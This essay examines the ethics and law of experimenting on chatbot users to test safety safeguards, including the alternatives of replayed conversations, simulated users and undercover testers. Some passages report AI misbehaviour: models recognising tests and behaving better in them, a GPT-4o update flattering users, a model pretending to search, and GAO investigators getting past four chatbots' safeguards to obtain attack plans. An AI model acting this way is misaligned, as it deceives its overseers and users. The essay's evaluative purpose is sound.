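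The AZT dispute could easily recur with chatbots. A company may have a safeguard that works well in English but never have built one for Swahili. It could say that a Swahili control group loses nothing, since Swahili speakers have no safeguard now. On MacKay's reasoning, the right comparison is with what Swahili speakers ought to have. He would excuse a trial that fell short of this if, among other things, people were unlikely to get the better policy soon and the agency running the trial was unable to supply it. A company that can build the safeguard but chooses not to would not qualify for this exception.

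### Two accepted practices can still carry a hidden risk

Researchers sometimes reassure participants that both arms of a trial are standard practice. That reassurance can be incomplete, as the SUPPORT trial shows. American hospitals ran the trial on 1,316 extremely premature babies between 2005 and 2009. Such babies need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes and blind them, and too little can injure the brain or kill. Doctors commonly kept blood oxygen saturation between 85% and 95% but did not know which part of that range was best.

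The researchers randomly assigned each baby to the lower part of the range, 85 to 89%, or the upper part, 91 to 95%. They altered the monitors so that staff who aimed for a reading of 88 to 92% would actually be aiming for the baby's assigned range. In 2010 they reported that severe eye disease affected 8.6% of surviving babies in the lower group and 17.9% in the upper group. But 19.9% of the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the upper group.

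In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections found that the consent forms had not properly told parents about the foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. Some forms said the study added no predictable risk because all the treatments were standard care. Many researchers and ethicists protested that nobody could have known more babies would die in one group, and the agency suspended its enforcement action.

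The trial probably met Freedman's standard, since experts disagreed and a competent doctor might have chosen either range. But outside the trial, a doctor could adjust a baby's oxygen across the whole span to suit the case, while babies in the trial were randomly assigned to stay near the end that risked eye damage or the end that risked death. A parent who feared one of those outcomes more than the other had reason to care which group their baby was in, even if experts thought the two groups equally well off overall.

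Equipoise therefore determines whether researchers may assign people at random, but not what those people should know. A company that compares a strict filter with a lenient one faces the same problem. Both filters may be common in the industry, but users with the strict one are more likely to be refused help they need, and users with the lenient one are more likely to get a harmful answer.

### Why people object to tests of harmless policies

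Some objections to randomised tests have a weaker basis. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he hangs them on posters, and others that he assigns patients at random to one method or the other to see which saves more lives. Participants rated his choice from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for badges, 4.35 for posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

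The pattern recurred in other stories. In one about ways of enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. Lack of consent was part of the complaint. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test mentioned missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. Nobody in the stories had consented to the policies either. An experiment on basic income, however, drew no more objections than the policies did.

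People object to applying an untested policy to half of a group but not to applying it to everyone, which Meyer had earlier named the "A/B illusion". The illusion could do damage, because managers who expect an outcry may skip the test and apply the policy to everyone, or run the test in secret.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics. Suppose half of the public scores policy A at 5 and policy B at 2, and the other half does the reverse, so that each policy averages 3.5. Everyone scores the experiment at 2, because half of its participants will get the policy that person considers bad. The experiment then looks much less popular than either policy, although nobody scores it below their less preferred policy. When the researchers corrected for this in seven of the nine scenarios, the aversion disappeared.

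In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own least favourite policy, and 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Across the scenarios, 44% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best. When the choice was between two blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic, 59% ranked the experiment best.

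A later team repeated one of the original studies, ran six more with altered designs, and reached a more sceptical conclusion (Mažar 2023, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*). Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact repetition produced the original effect, and that the other six changed the scenarios in several ways at once, for example by asking people to judge several hospitals on six measures. Most likely, a sizeable minority does dislike experiments as such, and its size depends heavily on how the choice is presented.

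An outcry over an A/B test does not prove that the test was wrong. But a company can defend a test by pointing to the A/B illusion only if neither version is known to be worse and the company would be entitled to give either one to everybody. A company that withholds a working safeguard from a tenth of its users can't use this defense, because giving the unprotected version to everybody would be wrong too.

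### How to tell whether a safeguard is in equipoise

The uncertainty must be about the welfare of the people in the test, but companies are often uncertain about something else. In an example from Polonioli and colleagues, a social network tests a new way of ranking posts to increase advertising revenue and judges the result by counting likes. Its staff may not know which version will get more likes, but that does not justify exposing anyone to danger. If experts agree that a safeguard protects users, then TikTok or any other company that is unsure only whether the safeguard will reduce revenue or engagement is not in equipoise.

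Doubt about the size of a safeguard's benefit is also not enough to justify withholding it from a control group. Miller and Brody's distinction is useful here even to people who reject their conclusion. Researchers may honestly not know how many people a safeguard protects, but if everyone agrees that it protects some, the control group is still worse off without it.

Real doubt about whether a safeguard improves people's welfare usually arises because it can backfire. It may raise false alarms, refuse harmless requests, or make people stop confiding in the one place where they had been honest. Doubt can also remain after a successful pilot. *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments*, from 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, discusses interventions that have worked in a small trial but might not work at scale. Similarly, a safeguard that does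 well with simulated users might not do well with real ones.

The relevant experts are harder to identify for chatbots than for medicine. Medicine has professional bodies, journals and shared practice, whereas much of what is known about a chatbot's failures is in the records of the company that makes it. Disagreement among the company's own employees is weak evidence, because a company could find two who disagree about almost anything. The test is meaningful only if the company shows its evidence to people it does not employ, including clinicians who know the harm in question, and asks which version they would want for a patient. If a reasonable minority would choose each version, neither group falls below London's standard.

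### One safeguard that qualifies and one that doesn't

Suppose a company has designed an alert for its chatbot. Users name a friend or relative in advance, and the chatbot contacts that person if software detects signs of a suicide plan. The company wants to compare the alert with its existing practice of showing a crisis number.

False alarms would be common because suicidal intent is rare. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a million users would include 1,500 who express suicidal intent in a given week. If the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will send 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, or about seven false alerts for each correct one. A false alert may only embarrass the user, but it may also reveal a secret to someone who will use it against them. People who hear about the alerts may stop mentioning suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues recorded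 that severely ill people dislike escalation, so they may be the most likely to stop. But an alert may also save a life by prompting a friend to visit in time, when showing the user a phone number may not be enough.

Informed clinicians could disagree about whether the alert would help, so it is probably in equipoise. On Freedman's view, that holds even though the company's engineers may feel certain that it will work. The control group keeps the crisis number, which the sceptical clinicians would have chosen for it.

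Now suppose the company has a filter that stops the chatbot from explaining suicide methods to users who say they want to die. It wants to switch the filter off for a random 1% of them to measure how much good it does. No clinician would choose the unfiltered version for a patient. Few experts doubt that making a suicide method harder to reach saves lives. Britain removed an easy method from people's kitchens in the 1960s and 1970s by replacing poisonous coal gas with natural gas. The yearly number of suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third between 1963 and 1975, though other things also changed in those years. The two versions of the chatbot are therefore not in equipoise, and the Declaration's exception doesn't permit the test, because death is irreversible.

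The company can still test this filter by comparing two versions that both refuse suicidal users but differ in how they treat a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who is writing a death scene. Experts may well disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be with people who show no sign of danger. Freedman defined equipoise for a particular population of patients, and a safeguard can likewise be in equipoise for one group of users but not for another. Sorting users into these groups is difficult because some people who say they are asking for a novel are asking for themselves. The safer design keeps the strict version for anyone the software cannot classify with confidence.

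### How equipoise ends

Equipoise depends on what experts believe, so evidence can end it at any time. For Freedman, it ends when no open-minded expert who knew the results would still prefer the losing treatment. This may happen long before the planned end of the trial if the benefit is bigger or a side effect is worse than expected. It will seldom happen after the first few results, which are too weak to persuade a sceptic. A stopping rule sets in advance how strong the results must be to end the trial early.

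Someone has to monitor the results during a trial. In medicine, this is often an independent data-monitoring committee, which sees the interim results while the researchers do not. Freedman thought such committees could not solve the problem with Fried's version of equipoise, because a doctor who agrees not to look at relevant results is neglecting his patient. Under clinical equipoise, whoever can see the data must judge whether it would convince the profession. Software companies can often watch results arrive day by day, so they can hardly claim not to know what the results show.

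In the test of the alert, equipoise might end for only some users. If the company learned that alerts were reaching violent partners, it would have to stop sending them for users at risk of abuse, even while the comparison remained fair for everyone else. Equipoise might also end because of outside evidence, such as a trial published by a rival company. And if the alert clearly prevented suicide attempts, the company would have to extend it to the control group at once.

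The test cannot resolve the doubt that justified it if the company measures the wrong thing. Suppose the company counts only how many users return the following week. Even after years of testing, a clinician choosing between the versions could not tell from the results whether the alert was saving lives or causing deaths. By Freedman's second condition, such a test should never have started.

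## Who must review an experiment and what consent the law requires

American law would not normally have stopped a chatbot company from running that uninformative test of the alert, or required it to show the plan to an outsider first. The United States has detailed rules for research on people, but they apply to research that is federally funded or regulated, and most company experiments are neither. Researchers call these rules the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

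### What the Common Rule requires

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Manipulating someone's environment counts as intervening, so an experiment that reorders a news feed or rewrites a chatbot's replies would involve human subjects. It is less clear whether red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, are human subjects, since the researcher mainly wants information about the system. A randomised test of a crisis response would also be a clinical trial, which the rule defines as a study that assigns people to interventions and measures the effect on their health or health-related behaviour.

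The IRB that reviews such a study needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no connection to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the choice of subjects is fair. Managers may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused.

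The board counts only the risks that come from the research and leaves out those of treatments the subjects would receive anyway. This rule makes sense in a hospital, but it would let a company leave out the ordinary risks of using its own chatbot.

### When a board may waive consent

The review and consent a study needs depend largely on whether it involves more than minimal risk. The Code of Federal Regulations defines risk as minimal when the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" that researchers anticipate are no greater "in and of themselves" than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical or psychological exams.

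The definition of minimal risk compares an experiment's risks with those of daily life, but it does not specify whose daily life. If a man talks to a chatbot about suicide every night, almost any experiment looks minimal-risk compared with his own daily life, which is already dangerous, but an experiment that might discourage him from calling for help does not when compared with a healthy person's. The separate rules for research on prisoners specify healthy persons. That is the better reading in general, because the other lets researchers take greater risks with people who are already worse off.

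A board may waive informed consent if it finds that a study meets all of these conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
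5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards.

A company could not meet the second condition just by saying that it has too many users to ask. According to guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, for instance because asking for consent would ruin the results. This is plausible for some A/B tests but harder to claim for crisis messages, since the Dutch helpline asked severely suicidal people for consent online and still recruited more than 1,200 of them.

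UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent* notes that consent can also be waived in emergency care. The Federal Register (1996) set conditions for these waivers, such as working out how long a treatment could still help and trying to reach the patient's representative within that time. Regulators had in mind patients who cannot speak for themselves, for example after a serious head injury, whereas a suicidal user typing to a chatbot can at least be asked for consent.

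A much looser waiver applies to research on public benefits and services run by state or local officials. The board need only find that the study examines such a programme and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The risks need not be minimal, but the board must still judge them reasonable. A city testing a benefits chatbot on its residents might therefore get a waiver more easily than a psychologist with a harmless questionnaire.

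### Extra rules for children

Stricter rules apply to children in research that the US health department conducts or funds. A parent must normally give permission, and a child who is capable of agreeing must actively agree, not just fail to object.

If a study involves more than minimal risk but may benefit the child directly, the benefit must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit to risk must be at least as good as that of the available alternatives. If the study offers the child no direct benefit, the risk can be no more than a "minor increase over minimal risk", the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's condition, and both parents must usually agree. The health secretary must approve any riskier study, after consulting experts and inviting public comment.

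A test that switched off a working crisis response for some teenagers would not benefit them, and a board could hardly call the added risk minor. Parental permission is also a problem, because a teenager may confide in a chatbot because he wants to keep something from his parents. The rules let a board waive permission where asking parents would not reasonably protect the child, as in cases of abuse or neglect, if the researchers replace it with another protection.

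### Why most company experiments fall outside the rule

The Common Rule usually doesn't apply to an experiment that a company pays for itself, however dangerous the experiment is. It does apply to federally funded experiments, because agencies may not spend money on human research that breaks the rule. An experiment with a university partner often needs review too, because many universities review all their staff's research on people, whoever pays for it. But if the company runs the experiment and gives the university anonymous results, the university's review board may conclude that its researchers are not studying human subjects.

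Medical-device law can also require review and consent. In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company that offers a chatbot as a treatment for depression must follow the Food and Drug Administration's rules on consent and review when it tests the chatbot on patients, even if it receives no federal money. A company that sells a very similar chatbot as a companion usually doesn't have to follow those rules. UCSF describes the FDA's rules as generally more restrictive than the Common Rule.

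Some states go further. Maryland requires anyone who conducts research on people there to follow the federal rules, regardless of funding. This could cover a national A/B test that includes users in Maryland, but the company might argue that it was improving a product, not doing research. The federal rules define research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company that keeps its results to itself can more easily deny doing research than one that publishes them. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their results secret.

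### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread online. It hid some friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and some containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of any given viewing of the feed. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

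Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, two academics who had worked on the study at Cornell University. When people saw fewer positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts. When they saw fewer negative posts, they used slightly fewer negative words.

Cornell's IRB decided that the project did not fall under its programme, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The university said its researchers had seen only the results, not individual users' data. But according to the published paper, all three authors designed the research. A board that considers only who handled the data can miss academics who helped decide what would happen to people.

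The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Forbes soon reported that the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word "research" four months after the experiment. In an expression of concern, the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

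An IRB might well have approved the study. Michelle Meyer, who later led the experiments on the A/B illusion, argued in 2014 that a board could have judged the risk minimal and waived consent, since users who knew what Facebook was doing to their feeds would have behaved differently. The tiny average effect supports her argument, though an average over so many people could hide a larger effect on a few who were already depressed. Facebook has no good excuse for failing to meet the fifth condition for a waiver, because it could easily have told users about the study afterwards.

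### Koko's chatbot

In March 2023, the technology site Motherboard reported on an experiment by Koko, a peer-support service that was by then a nonprofit. Koko had found young people at risk on platforms such as Facebook and Tumblr and steered them to a chatbot, which gave some of them, chosen at random, a short interactive exercise and the others the usual crisis resources. Koko did not obtain their informed consent. It had worked with academics, but their university's review board did not treat the work as research on human subjects. Two months earlier, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris had caused an outcry by announcing that the service had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help write support messages to about 4,000 people.

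Morris defended the experiment by saying that the control group received what social platforms already offered people in crisis, and that the aim was to show the platforms something better. On the evidence available then, that is a fair answer to the charge that Koko left people unprotected, but it does not answer the complaint about consent. The people in the study were young, in distress, and looking for help, and agreeing to a service's privacy policy at such a moment does not show whether they would have agreed to join an experiment.

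The Facebook and Koko experiments became public because the experimenters published them. A company that ran the same tests without disclosing them would have avoided the criticism Facebook and Koko received.

### What European law adds

The EU AI Act applies to companies regardless of who funds their experiments. Article 60 allows a company to test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before launch, if it meets several requirements. The company must first submit a plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test may last up to six months, and the company may extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

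During the test, qualified staff must oversee the system, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The company must also appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and report serious incidents. Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, any possible inconvenience, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and their right to refuse or to leave at any time without giving a reason. Those who leave may have their personal data deleted. Police forces may test without consent only if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test does not harm the people involved.

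These rules are stricter than any that American companies face at home, but they would rarely protect a chatbot's users. They cover the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. The list does not include ordinary chatbots or social media feeds. The rules also apply only before a system goes on the market, so they do not govern an A/B test on a product already in use. Even if the rules applied, a chatbot's effects would be hard to reverse, because a company cannot take back a reply that a suicidal user has read.

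The 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postpone the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, but the testing rules still start on 2 August 2026.

### Two American bills on children's safety

The most relevant bills in Congress concern children. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales. The rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), would impose a duty of care to prevent a wider range of harms, including depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The House bill contains a version of KOSA without that duty.

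A Senate committee voted unanimously on 5 August to send KOSA to the full chamber (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The two chambers had not agreed by October (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*). In mid-November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described senators using the annual defence bill to advance a separate measure on child sexual exploitation. Neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act had become law by early December 2026.

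Under a duty of care, a company would have to justify its experiments if regulators asked, but it would not have to put them before a review board. The Senate bill, as summarised in The Lobby News' *S. 1748*, would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' online activity, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce this. A company that withheld a working safeguard from randomly chosen teenagers, as TikTok's critics allege in lawsuits and a letter from senators, would have trouble showing that it had used reasonable care. It would have a much stronger defence if the test was in equipoise, meaning there was real uncertainty about which group would fare better. The duty could also discourage testing, because a company may fear that its findings will be used as evidence against it.

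Both bills would restrict research on children more directly. The Congressional Research Service reports that the KIDS Act would bar platforms from market or product-focused research on users they know to be minors, with limited exceptions. According to Rep. Guthrie's office (2026), the March 2026 version exempted research used to improve privacy, security, safety and transparency. The Lobby News reports that the Senate bill is stricter and would forbid market or product research on children under 13 and require parental consent for those under 17.

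The wording of any exception matters. If a law counts A/B tests as product research and has no exception for safety, a company could not test a new safeguard on 12-year-olds, even with their parents' permission, but could launch it untested for every 12-year-old on the platform. Such a law would reflect the A/B illusion by treating the test as worse than the untested launch.

### Is accepting the terms of service enough?

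For most A/B tests, a company's only evidence of consent is that users accepted its terms. Polonioli and colleagues consider this weak, since most people never read the terms and could not learn from them what a particular experiment involves. Such terms fall far short of the Common Rule, which requires researchers seeking consent to begin with a short account of the facts most likely to affect a person's decision. Researchers may not ask people to give up legal rights, and must let them leave the study without losing anything else they are entitled to. But chatbot users can often leave an experiment only by giving up the chatbot.

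Polonioli and colleagues would accept agreement to the terms of service in place of explicit consent for low-risk experiments, if users can opt out at any time. Where the risk is minimal and asking first is impracticable, they would accept telling people afterwards. They are more demanding about changes to a product's underlying algorithms, because users cannot see these as they can see a new button. Most changes to a chatbot's safeguards are of this kind. A user could not tell, for example, that a chatbot had become slower to mention a crisis line.

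Companies object that asking for consent would spoil many experiments, and sometimes they are right. The Common Rule suggests a partial solution. Its exemption for brief, harmless studies of behaviour lets researchers mislead adults who have agreed in advance that they may not be told a study's purpose or may be misled about it. A company could likewise ask users, in a separate question when they open an account, whether they would take part in safety experiments whose details they will learn only later. Most people would then decide while calm rather than in a crisis. The volunteers might not be typical, and such general agreement could not justify a serious risk. But the company would have real permission from the users it tested, and it could leave out anyone who refused.

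Compensating participants can also make consent more genuine, because they would have to know they were in an experiment. Polonioli and colleagues suggest offering compensation, perhaps access to premium features, when a review finds significant risks. The cost would discourage companies from running needless experiments.

### Can a company review itself?

Microsoft and Meta have set up internal review boards. Polonioli and colleagues welcome such boards for research with more than minimal risk, but doubt that they can be fully independent. They note that Facebook's own board had approved the emotional-contagion study, an arrangement critics compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. University boards are not fully independent either, since the Common Rule requires only one member from outside the institution. But a university seldom depends on the result of a single study the way a company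 may depend on a product, and university managers cannot overrule a board's refusal.

Sending every experiment to an outside board would create other problems. Companies run A/B tests constantly and often need answers quickly, but IRBs are slow and may lack the expertise to review these tests. Polonioli and colleagues cite a finding that only 6% of IRBs had adequate tools for assessing internet research. They therefore favour mixed boards of employees and outsiders, and suggest that companies publish the boards' deliberations or at least release them on request.

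To keep reviews moving, their proposal would let the internal members approve a test alone if they all agree and either the review has taken too long or the outsiders are not cooperating. But the internal members might judge an outsider uncooperative when she is delaying because the company they work for has not answered her questions. A company could limit this shortcut to changes that carry no more than minimal risk. For a test on suicidal users, the outsiders should have to agree, however long that takes.

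The board also needs the power to suspend a test after it has begun. Polonioli and colleagues ask companies to plan in advance how they will monitor an experiment and when they will pause or end it, and to record this on a short public "A/B Test Card" with 15 questions about the experiment's purpose, risks and consent. The card alone cannot stop an experiment. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm, and must report its reasons to the institution and the federal agency. A company board with the same power would need to see the results as they arrive and have someone outside the company to report to.

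## Tests that expose no ordinary user

Before a review board weighs the risks of an experiment, it should ask whether the experiment needs people at all. The Nuremberg Code allows experiments on people only for results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study", and the Belmont Report and WHO's working group set much the same condition. Under this rule of necessity, a company testing AI safeguards may expose people to a harm only to answer a question it cannot answer otherwise.

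Companies will often reply that the alternatives are too slow. WHO's working group counted speed in favour of challenge trials because people were dying while researchers waited. A company can fairly make the same argument if a delay would leave users unprotected, but not if the delay would only postpone a product's release.

### Fixed prompts and replayed conversations

The simplest alternative is a fixed set of test prompts, each with a list of what a good answer would do. In one example from Morrin and colleagues, the user mentions losing a job and then asks for information that someone planning suicide might want. GPT-5 supplied it, but a good reply would recognise the possible danger, respond to the distress and withhold the information.

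Fixed prompts are cheap and easy to repeat, but once developers have trained a model on them, a high score may mean only that the model has learned the test. Models can also recognise many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests of coding, mathematics and misbehaviour as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a user. Prompts also cover only the dangers their writers thought of, and OpenAI's offline tests failed to detect that a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model flattered users.

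Williams and colleagues avoid some of these problems by replaying real conversations. They take a random sample of recent chats, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Software grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. A company could test a new filter in the same way.

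OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay as a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and 35.2 occurred.

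OpenAI does not expect replay to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion weekly users, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a week even if each user sent only one message.

Replay exposes nobody to the new model, but it uses people's private conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, where some people may say what they least want recorded.

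Outsiders can't see a company's records, but they can replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to make public. On average, their forecasts of misalignment rates were within a factor of about three of the real rates. About two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two user messages, so an auditor could learn little from them about harm that develops slowly.

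Replay has a more basic limit when a safeguard is supposed to change what the user does. It can show how often and how tactfully the chatbot asks suicidal users what is stopping them from calling a crisis line, but it can't show how they would respond, because the users in the record were answering a different message. To continue the conversation, the company needs someone or something to play the user.

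### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a particular kind of person. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, to create 30 characters who talked to nine chatbots. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios, including what the chatbot needed to notice and what support the teenager had, and the conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges. Four clinicians read ten of the conversations to judge which of two simulators sounded more like a teenager.

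Simulators can be poor stand-ins for people even in ordinary customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do tasks that researchers normally give simulators, such as booking a flight through an AI agent. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative and too rarely frustrated, which made the agent look more successful than it was.

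Tests with simulated users can also underestimate how well an agent does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which the agent never completed one group of tasks with simulated users but completed 30.8% of them with real Americans. On another group, it succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with real ones. A company therefore can't correct for its simulator's errors just by lowering every score.

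A finding in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) matters more for safeguards. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's real reply with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

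That simulator behaved more like a fact-checker than a person with an opinion. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that a grading model considered false, the simulator objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users.

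This could badly mislead a company that is testing a safeguard against delusions. The danger is that a chatbot will agree with a false belief and make the user more certain of it. A simulated user who keeps correcting the belief would make an agreeable chatbot look safe. Huang's users were not delusional as a group, so the size of the error in such a test is unknown. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators pushed back more after a challenge than after an endorsement, as real users do, but all three pushed back far more often than real users in both cases. Researchers therefore need to check each simulator separately.

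### Running a safeguard silently

Engineers can also run a new safeguard beside the live system without letting it act. This method would suit the alert that contacts a suicidal user's friend. The software would scan current conversations and record whom it would have contacted, but send nothing. Clinicians would then read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate how many alerts would have been false and how many people in danger the software had missed.

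A silent run, in which the system sends no alerts, would catch false alarms before they revealed a secret to the wrong person. It could not show whether people stop confiding in a chatbot that may alert their friends, because the users wouldn't know about the alerts.

Silent running also creates a duty to help, which replaying old records seldom does. If a clinician reads that someone plans to die tonight and the live chatbot has missed it, she must do more than mark the case as a correct detection. Otherwise she would be watching a danger she could reduce, as the Tuskegee researchers did. The company should decide before the run who will read urgent cases, how quickly, and what help they will offer. Helping these people would lose the company a little data, but that is not a good reason to leave them alone.

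### Testers who pose as users

Outsiders usually can't replay a company's records or run software beside its chatbot. They can open accounts and pretend to be users.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the nonprofit published in October, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts. The testers used the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before the launch, in July and early August, and again after it. Since the prompts did not change, any difference in the replies must have come from ChatGPT, though OpenAI may have changed more than the teen protections in those weeks.

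Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to parents. Another tester wrote about making a plan to "end it" and triggered no alert in 30 minutes. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

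OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). If the alerts depend on a user's history, a tester's new account may be a poor imitation of a real teenager's. But some real teenagers also have new accounts, and their parents would reasonably expect an alert about a suicide plan on the first day. Testers who pose as people in danger are good at finding missed alerts. To learn how often the software sends parents false alerts, OpenAI would need to study ordinary conversations.

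The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used undercover accounts to ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, all four chatbots' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing or by suspending the account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and within 12 hours each chatbot had produced information that GAO judged feasible to use. Two of the plans involved explosives, and two targeted the electrical grid.

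*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that each GAO test was to end when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The investigators checked the plans with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested places, but built no device. They wanted to know whether a determined person could get past the safeguards, and they could find that out without making a weapon. The four successes don't show how often such attempts succeed or, since the information was not new, how many more attacks to expect.

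OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and concluded that only three fell short of its policies. That count is compatible with GAO's finding, because someone can assemble a dangerous plan from replies that each look acceptable, and a company that grades replies one at a time may miss it.

Testers who pose as users also can't tell how many real users encounter the failures they find. *Chatbots and Mental Health*, by De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, combined a performance test of several companion apps with records of real conversations on two such apps. The apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly, and a "non-negligible minority" of the recorded conversations involved a mental health crisis. These findings are evidence that the failures mattered in ordinary use, and the study obtained them without exposing anyone in crisis to a new version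 of an app.

### What a transcript leaves out

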